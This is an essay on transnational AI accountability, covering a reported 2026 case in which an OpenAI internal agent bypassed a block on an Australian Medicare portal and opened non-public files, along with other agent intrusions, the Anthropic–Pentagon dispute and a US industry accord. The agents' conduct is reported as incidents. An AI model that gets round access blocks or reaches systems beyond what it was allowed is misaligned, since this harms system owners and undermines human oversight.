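# Transnational guardrails for AI: public voice and accountability as checks on governments and companies

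## Who decides about advanced AI, and what accountability means

Transnational guardrails for artificial intelligence are rules and institutions that limit how companies and governments build and use AI across national borders. Some are legally binding, while others rely on promises or the threat of bad publicity. Most of the debate about them concerns frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, and frontier developers, the companies that build them. There are few frontier developers, and the best known in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all have their headquarters in the United States. People in nearly every country use their products or feel the effects of other people's use. Guardrails therefore raise a technical question about which limits would make AI safer, and an older political question about who may hold the powerful to account when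 their decisions affect people living under another government.

A fairly small incident in Australia in 2026 contains most of the difficulties.

### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was gathering figures on medical spending. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as visiting websites, without a person directing each one. This agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compiled a timeline from official emails in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. According to that timeline, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal blocked some of its requests,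 but the agent bypassed the block and opened files that the government had not made public. This happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, the date that other accounts give.

OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. A company spokesperson said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the agent had opened material including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

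Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the Medicare intrusion at the time. In July other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm, and OpenAI began to search its old records for similar incidents. Its security team had written up the intrusion by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the intrusion happened. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses to collect security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The public heard on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to reporters in New York.

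The government's conduct was also flawed. On 18 September, the security chief of Services Australia texted the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". Australians know this because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and the minister, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of it on 23 November.

Two parliamentary inquiries took up the matter, and press reports sometimes confuse them. A Greens-led Senate inquiry into AI and data centres asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Stan (2026) reported in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* that neither agreed to come on that date, and that OpenAI cited the short notice. The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence met in Sydney on 6 October,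 and OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined this hearing too, but Stan had reported a week before the hearing that the joint committee had never asked for him.

Either committee would have had difficulty forcing him to come from abroad, although the Senate's powers are very wide on paper. The Australian Senate's *The Senate's Power to Obtain Evidence* describes a power to require attendance, answers and documents that has no known legal limits. Parliament may fine or imprison people for contempt, but by July 2023 the Senate had never done either, according to the Australian Senate's *Rights and responsibilities of witnesses before Senate committees*. A joint committee takes its powers from the resolution that sets it up, which ordinarily lets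 it call for people and papers. Neither Senate paper deals with a witness who stays abroad. A Russian-language news report, *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026), states that the Senate committee could not compel executives outside Australia, but gives no legal basis for this. A summons relies on the threat of a penalty, and an Australian penalty is hard to enforce against someone who does not travel to Australia. An order for documents held in San Francisco would meet the same obstacle.

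Kwon appeared before the joint committee voluntarily. The committee could not fine OpenAI for the intrusion, and parliamentary privilege prevented prosecutors from using his testimony against him in court. But he did apologize at the hearing, and he said the company had waited because it wanted more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

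The committee wrote to the prime minister with early advice on 12 October. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of AI rules. The hearing does not fully explain these steps, since the government had already committed in July to legislate national AI standards. None of this was law by early December 2026, and ministers expected to bring the standards to parliament in 2027. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime over the June intrusion and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's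 Medicare breach*.

### The parts of accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which can mean little more than good behaviour. To find out whether accountability in Bovens's sense exists in a given case, one asks who answers to whom, by what standard and with what consequence.

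In the Medicare case, OpenAI answered through one senior executive to a committee of 12 Australian members of parliament and senators. The arrangement otherwise looks sound, but OpenAI entered it by choice and there was no outside standard for reporting the breach. Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for AI-related security incidents, and Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports. The company was therefore writing the rule by which others might judge it. Jo Briskey, who chaired the committee, judged the breach "utterly unacceptable", but she could cite no rule that set a reporting deadline in hours or days.

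The consequences were even weaker, amounting to an embarrassing day and the prospect of stricter law later. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction separates accountability from merely supplying information, even if the forum never punishes anyone. By that test, the hearing of 6 October is a borderline case. Services Australia, by contrast, answered to a minister who could give it orders, and the minister answered to a parliament that could remove her government.

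Requiring companies to disclose problems can also conflict with punishing them. The joint committee's final report proposes that regulators should not base penalties on what companies must disclose to certain authorities about possible unauthorized activity, though regulators could still investigate on their own. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, reports this proposal alongside a call for clear reporting deadlines and for evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". Limiting penalties in this way makes sense where the company holds nearly all the evidence, because a firm that expects a fine for every report has a reason to look less hard for problems.

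Bovens leaves open which forum ought to do the judging. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), by the American political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, takes up that problem by contrasting two models. In the delegation model, those who entrusted an actor with power judge how it uses that power, as voters judge a government or shareholders judge a board. In the participation model, the people affected by the actor's conduct judge it. Within a democracy the two groups overlap a good deal, because those who elect the government also live under its laws. Across borders the two groups differ. OpenAI got its powers from its directors and investors and from the American authorities that license and regulate it. Australians who rely on Medicare had no part in granting those powers and no way to withdraw them.

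Grant and Keohane also list seven mechanisms through which someone can impose a cost on a power-holder.

| Mechanism | How it works | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A superior instructs, demotes or dismisses a subordinate | The Australian minister called Services Australia to an urgent meeting about the breach |
| Supervisory | One organization oversees another that acts on its behalf | Parliament obtained the government's emails about the breach at a senator's request |
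| Fiscal | A funder demands accounts and can withhold money | A parliament that pays for an AI safety institute can cut its budget |
| Legal | A court applies a formal rule | A court could convict a developer under a new offence of failing to prevent harm by its model, if Australia adopts one |
| Market | Customers and investors take their money elsewhere | A business moves its work to another developer's model after a breach |
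| Peer | Organizations of the same kind judge one another | AI safety institutes decide whether to rely on each other's tests |
| Reputational | The public and the press think worse of the power-holder | OpenAI apologized to Australians in a blog post and again in Sydney |

Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability all require someone with formal authority over the power-holder. Australians had that authority over their own government, but over OpenAI they had at most the law, which had not yet caught up. Market, peer and reputational pressure can cross borders without such authority, but each was limited in this case. OpenAI's agent could enter the portal without any Australian being a customer, so a boycott would have depended on people the breach had not affected. Reputational pressure requires people to know what happened, and for almost a month OpenAI alone decided whether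 anyone in Australia would find out.

The concept of accountability also has a limit. Grant and Keohane treat it as happening after the fact, when others review what someone has done and may impose a sanction. Fear of sanctions can restrain later actors, but that is little help when the harm can't be undone. Many proposed guardrails therefore work beforehand, through tests before release or a power to halt a dangerous training run. These are checks on power in a broader sense, and the people who use them must still be accountable for how they do so.

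### Why companies and governments dominate

Computing power is the most visible reason. Building a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialized chips, which few organizations own. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in Geneva on 19 November 2026 that five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. The Straits Times' *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, an agency report of the speech, doesn't name the five companies or give the data behind the figure, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their capacity from larger firms, which adds a second layer of private decision-makers behind the developers.

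OpenAI's own clean-up gives some sense of the cost. In early October the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day, and using around 7,000 dedicated chips, to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. A university or charity would need about $15 million a month to repeat the search, and OpenAI would have to hand over the records. Even 7,000 chips is a modest number in this industry. Meta reported using more than 16,000 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

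Money would not be enough, because the firms hold the knowledge of the models. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company had looked for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. He may well be right, but the committee had no means of checking this, or Kwon's statement that OpenAI knew of no further Australian cases. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers of access to models among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But companies set different thresholds for what is safe and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls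 for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Independent evaluators, the outside bodies that test a model or check a developer's safety practice, have no guaranteed access, and even the government's own AI Security Institute depends on the companies' cooperation. Former employees could provide some of the missing information, and some gave evidence, but they also described contracts and financial losses that discourage staff from speaking up.

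Governments see more than the public does and tend not to share it. Australia's government published the 18 recommendations of its review but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. That may be a good reason, since a list of weak points in government systems would help an attacker, but without the report voters must take ministers' word that the defences are strong. Military purchasing makes the problem worse. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A large buyer has financial power over a supplier, perhaps more than most regulators have, but it uses that power in private and for its own ends. It also gains an interest in the supplier's success, which a regulator should not have.

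A government that fears falling behind rival states will also hesitate to slow its own developers, and it may try to hold back those of other countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties in the US Congress pressed that month for stricter controls on exports of advanced chips. The Australian joint committee recorded evidence that export controls and suppliers' choices can affect Australia's access to advanced AI, even when they come from close allies. Middle powers, the states other than the United States and China whose wealth, markets or technology make them significant in AI, therefore have a reason to court the companies they mean to regulate. In the autumn of 2026, Australia was planning penalties for frontier developers while encouraging them to train models in Australia, believing this would give its authorities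 "access and influence".

Last, many of the people AI harms cannot vote where the decisions about it are made. Homeland Security Newswire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives two examples, neither involving frontier models. Cancer-detection systems trained on data from rich countries misdiagnose patients in poorer ones because the data left out those patients' skin tones and patterns of disease. European authorities use AI to check the identity and credibility of asylum seekers, who could be sent back to danger because of a process they cannot inspect. A patient can at least appeal to her own government, which might refuse to license the product. But an asylum seeker has usually fled the government that owes him a hearing, and the one deciding his claim owes him much less.

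Many philosophers hold that everyone whom a decision affects should have some say in it, but existing institutions rarely work that way. People in these positions lack both a vote and standing, which is the recognized right to bring a complaint before a body that must answer it. Even the Australians, citizens of a rich democracy with a capable parliament, had to rely on Kwon's willingness to fly to Sydney. Of all legislatures, the US Congress has the surest power over Kwon and Altman, because they live within its jurisdiction. After the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Australians had no vote, the Democrats who were to chair its committees promised investigations of AI companies, and one senator joked about how many subpoenas they would issue.

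### Transnational and intergovernmental arrangements

The obvious response to a problem that crosses borders is an institution that crosses them too. Such arrangements can be intergovernmental or transnational. States set up and run intergovernmental arrangements, which include the UN's work on AI and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty. In transnational arrangements, companies, associations or individuals take part alongside states.

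Whether a body is intergovernmental or transnational determines who can complain to it. An intergovernmental body normally hears about a person's interests through her own government, which may have other priorities or may itself be the cause of the complaint. A transnational body can hear from her directly, or from a union or rights group that speaks for her, but it usually lacks a state's power to compel. Loose forms of both already exist in AI. By October 2026, OpenAI had directly notified more than 100 affected organizations around the world of security incidents involving its agents. This relationship was one-sided, because OpenAI held the records and chose when to write. The Australian joint committee suggested a firmer arrangement, in which developers that train their models abroad could meet Australian requirements through the network of AI safety institutes in different countries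 and related organizations. A national law would require developers to comply, but foreign evaluators would provide the access, so the plan would depend on other governments having evaluators whom the companies let in.

People who accept this account of the problem still disagree about who should hold the power to judge. Some would leave it with elected governments, while others prefer rules that the industry writes and outsiders check, or want international institutions to take the lead. Still others would give a formal say to citizens chosen by lot, or rely on independent watchdogs backed by organized public pressure. Much of the disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can help settle: whether public pressure changes what governments and companies do; whether citizens' panels reach sound judgements and anyone acts on them; whether people can hold powerful bodies to account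 across borders; and whether limits can work if the United States, China or the leading companies refuse them.

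## The case for leaving decisions to elected governments

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made this case twice in the autumn of 2026. In September he told the UN General Assembly that fundamental decisions about AI "must be taken by elected governments who serve working people" (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). According to the same source, he wants governments to ensure that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that the technology stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

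### Mandate, compulsion and secrecy

The argument starts from the mandate that governments get from elections. Every adult citizen has an equal vote on who governs, and can vote to remove them a few years later. Only a company's investors can vote out its directors. A campaign group may speak for many people, but it chooses its own cause, and people who disagree with it cannot remove its leaders.

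In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri applies this argument to military AI. He credits Anthropic with resisting its government more forcefully than any other large AI company. Even so, he thinks the choice of whether AI should pick bombing targets belongs to "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics", and should not depend on one chief executive's courage. A company can also drop its commitments. In late February 2026 Anthropic abandoned its pledge not to train or release models until adequate safety measures were in place, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Unlike a law, the pledge bound only Anthropic, and the company's chief scientist explained that promises by one firm made little sense if its competitors were "blazing ahead".

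Only states can make such rules compulsory, because they can fine a company, seize its records and imprison its officers. A government that relies on goodwill has much less power, as Britain found when Anthropic declined to give the country's AI Security Institute access to its latest model before release. Koopman reports that MPs then summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss whether the law should require testing before release. Burnham's government is also taking a bill through parliament that would make hospitals, energy suppliers, data centres and similar organizations report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The bill is not aimed mainly at frontier developers, but it would set the kind of deadline that Australia lacked in the Medicare case.

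Some decisions also need secrecy. Anyone who judges whether a model could help an attacker break into a power grid must see details that the attacker could use. Governments have cleared staff and secure buildings for this, and in a democracy a few legislators and judges can examine at least some of the staff's work. Companies and watchdogs often lack the access they would need. Anthropic, for example, could not directly see how the US military used its models.

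A mandate determines who decides, but not what they should decide. President Donald Trump also believes that elected leaders should control AI, and he concluded in September that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A government with the power to act also might not use it. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Burnham's ministers were presenting Britain as a leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

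### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The hardest test of the argument from mandate was a contract dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

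The most detailed public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

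Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

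Abiri cites press reports that US Central Command still relied on Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification in the strikes on Iran, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly.

### Whether a supplier may limit lawful state use

The government's position deserves to be taken seriously. Congress makes the law, the president commands the armed forces, and voters can replace both. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use puts its own judgement above that of elected officials. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael objected to terms "that would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

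The Department had a practical worry too. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either of the two prohibitions. No commander would want to make that call in the middle of an attack. The Department also feared that Anthropic could build its moral views into a future model without telling anyone. The principle mattered more to the Department than the two uses did, since it said it did not intend to use Claude for either, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

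Anthropic accepted part of this. Amodei wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that his company had never objected to any particular operation. He defended the prohibitions mainly as a manufacturer's judgement of its product, since Anthropic had concluded from its tests that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". He offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

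Amodei's point about surveillance is the stronger of his two because it challenges the government's reliance on the word "lawful". The government's argument depends on the legislature's authority, so it is weak where legislators have never considered the practice in question. The offer to leave also matters, because a supplier that can be replaced has no veto. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

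Lin treated the government's choice of vendor as beyond dispute, and the mandate argument supports her view. A government that wants an AI model without conditions may buy one from another vendor. It is much harder to use a mandate to justify banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, which feared the ban would contribute to billions of dollars in lost revenue in 2026.

### What the courts decided

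Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on nearly every claim in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The statute before her defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. It requires the secretary to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and she found nothing in the record showing which alternatives he had considered. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery.

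By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 25 September a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one.

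Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how two courts could reach opposite results on the same conduct. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the statute in the California case requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but held that the other statute requires only a reasonable fear that the product will fail. The judges wrote that what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Lin thought minor, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic fixed the problem.

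The panel also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not a supply chain risk.

The two rulings together left the Department free to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Civilian agencies could still buy it. That is close to the line between choosing a supplier and punishing one, though the company still carried an official label previously used against foreign adversaries.

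On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

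### Governments as customers

The dispute gives critics of this view their strongest evidence. A government that writes the rules for AI also uses AI to gather intelligence and fight wars, and as a user it wants few limits. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Department contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. He was therefore deciding whether his own department's use of AI should be limited. Voters could hardly correct him, because they don't see classified work.

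Defenders of elected government reply that government consists of several institutions meant to obstruct one another. A judge stopped most of the measures against Anthropic within a month. Congress had attached conditions to the secretary's power 16 years earlier, and he lost in California partly because he did not meet them.

But courts are a limited remedy. The D.C. Circuit read an ambiguous statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. No judge in either case had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, because the lawsuits concerned how the government treated a critic. Even if Anthropic had won on every claim, the Department could still have bought a model without restrictions from a competitor.

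A legislature could close that gap. If Congress prohibited the two uses, or set conditions for them, the law would bind the Department whichever model it bought, and would not depend on whether a company had the resolve or the money to refuse. This seems to me the best argument for leaving such decisions to elected governments, and it applies to legislatures in particular. In 2026, members of the executive invoked the voters' mandate most loudly, and they wanted fewer limits than their supplier did.

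### Rewarding and punishing companies

Regulators need discretion, and a government can use that discretion to help its friends and frighten its critics. In the autumn of 2026 Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) discusses this threat alongside an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. The FTC had been quietly investigating possible harms to consumers across the industry for several weeks when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement, on 29 September. Several of the companies under investigation signed it, and Ferguson revealed the inquiry the next morning. Days later Trump appointed him to a task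 force that manages the government's relations with the same companies.

None of this proves that officials are using the inquiry to make the industry conform, and Austin claims only that they "may be" using the threat of enforcement that way. AI products may well harm consumers, and a regulator that ignored the possibility would be failing at its job. The threat also has not deterred everyone. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

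The arrangement is still bad. Developers say that antitrust law is the biggest obstacle to working together on safety, and the Accord appears to allow them to meet and set standards. But the administration can tolerate cooperation it likes and prosecute cooperation that slows development. A company that cannot predict whether it will be prosecuted has good reason to ask the White House before cooperating.

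Courts are again part of the reply. In a retaliation case like Anthropic's, a company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the officials' actions. The officials must then show that they would have acted the same way regardless. Few countries offer this much protection, but it works best when officials state their motives openly, such as on social media, and more careful officials would leave less evidence. Litigation is also slow. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about doing business with it, and a smaller firm might not have survived until the judgment.

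Clear statutes would do more, because a fixed reporting deadline or a published test leaves officials less discretion. Elections are the other remedy. The midterms of November 2026 changed who would chair congressional committees, and a later president could withdraw the designation. But a change of government only replaces the person who holds the discretion. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, the next defense secretary will have the same power over every contractor.

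Elections also give a government little information about what voters want on any one subject. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, while their elected president was threatening companies that slowed down. A defender of elected governments can fairly answer that a poll isn't a mandate and that voters may care less about AI than about the cost of living. But in that case, winning an election is weak evidence that voters consent to a particular AI policy.

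### People outside the electorate

The two prohibitions that Anthropic defended show how easily foreigners are overlooked in this debate. One covered only mass surveillance of Americans. The other, a limit on autonomous weapons, would have protected people abroad, who are the most likely targets, but neither the Department nor the company is accountable to them. Iranians and Australians have no say in American elections, and people whose own governments are weak or undemocratic may have no effective representative anywhere.

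Burnham argues that elected governments should agree on common rules and then apply them at home, as the G20 group of large economies did after the 2008 financial crisis. Britain chairs the group in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit that November. He has also offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute. Under this plan, an Australian would depend on her own government to represent her, and could vote it out if it did so badly. Governments can also act alone by setting conditions for companies that sell in their markets, as the EU has done with its AI Act.

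This is a reasonable answer for citizens of rich democracies. It does less for people in states that have no seat of their own in the G20, or in members such as China and Saudi Arabia, whose national leaders do not face competitive elections. It also needs the consent of the United States, where the best-known frontier developers are based. A few hours before Burnham spoke at the UN, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised that America would "encourage it, not rein it in".

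## The case for industry rules with outside checks

A frontier developer can apply one rule in every country it serves without waiting for any government to agree. When Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, Australians and Iranians wait as long as Americans do. Supporters of industry rules think this reach makes up for a weakness of elected governments, whose authority mostly stops at the border. They would let developers regulate themselves by writing their own technical rules, and have outsiders check whether the companies follow them.

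### Knowledge, speed and competition

Developers also know their systems better than anyone else. They have the training records, the results of failed tests and the engineers who can explain both, so a legislator who wants to limit a dangerous capability has to ask them how to measure it. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the companies already have internal safety systems and now need independent standards and audits. He prefers these to a regulator controlled by the White House, and the Department of Defense's treatment of Anthropic gives reason to worry about such control.

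However, a developer can understand how it built a model and still miss what the model does. In mid-2026 OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions, but researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found them, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

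The argument that companies can act faster than governments is easier to document. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September he added that companies should set standards together while legislation is under way, because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). Events that autumn partly support him. Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators and was working with some by the end of November, whereas Australia's planned standards would not reach parliament before 2027. But companies move faster partly because they don't need anyone else's agreement, and they can reverse their decisions just as quickly.

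Critics usually object that competition pushes companies to cut corners. Amodei accepts this but claims that competition can also create a "race to the top". He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits join because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, which is at least one public example. Otherwise the evidence is mostly Amodei's own account of his recruiting, and he is not a neutral source.

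Amodei also concedes that a company does the most to raise other companies' standards when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff because Anthropic's example draws competitors into a race for more powerful models as well as better safety. Amodei can't be cited as favoring self-regulation alone, since he writes in his essay, as quoted in the same post, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

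### Evaluators inside the companies

Most frontier developers began with a safety policy, which describes dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take against them. It binds only the company's own staff, and the company can rewrite it. Law can make these policies slightly more binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document for that purpose alongside its main policy. The promises the state can enforce may therefore differ from those the company advertises.

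Amodei's September 2026 proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was meant to let outsiders see whether a company keeps its promises. It set out three steps: evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to help build its successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Companies would need the government's help to agree on speed limits because of antitrust law.

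The evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could question staff directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei gives METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example of an organization that could do the work.

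This would have been useful in the Medicare case, where nobody outside OpenAI could look at the records for almost three months. However, according to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in without giving them complete employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That concern is legitimate, but a company could also use it to justify refusing almost any request for access.

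Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors report to a public authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. Evaluators at Anthropic can ask questions and publish criticism, but they cannot stop a release, and Anthropic could withdraw its invitation. Doing so would damage its reputation, perhaps badly, but would carry no legal penalty.

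His second essay, published on 30 November, is largely an attempt to fix this by law. He proposes that Congress require risk assessments, independent tests and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest model to train another, as reported in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from being sued. Both points matter because companies often support regulation to escape something worse for them.

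### The White House Accord

The US government chose a weaker arrangement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

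Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for reading the reports and getting problems fixed. The companies would also meet to set standards. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

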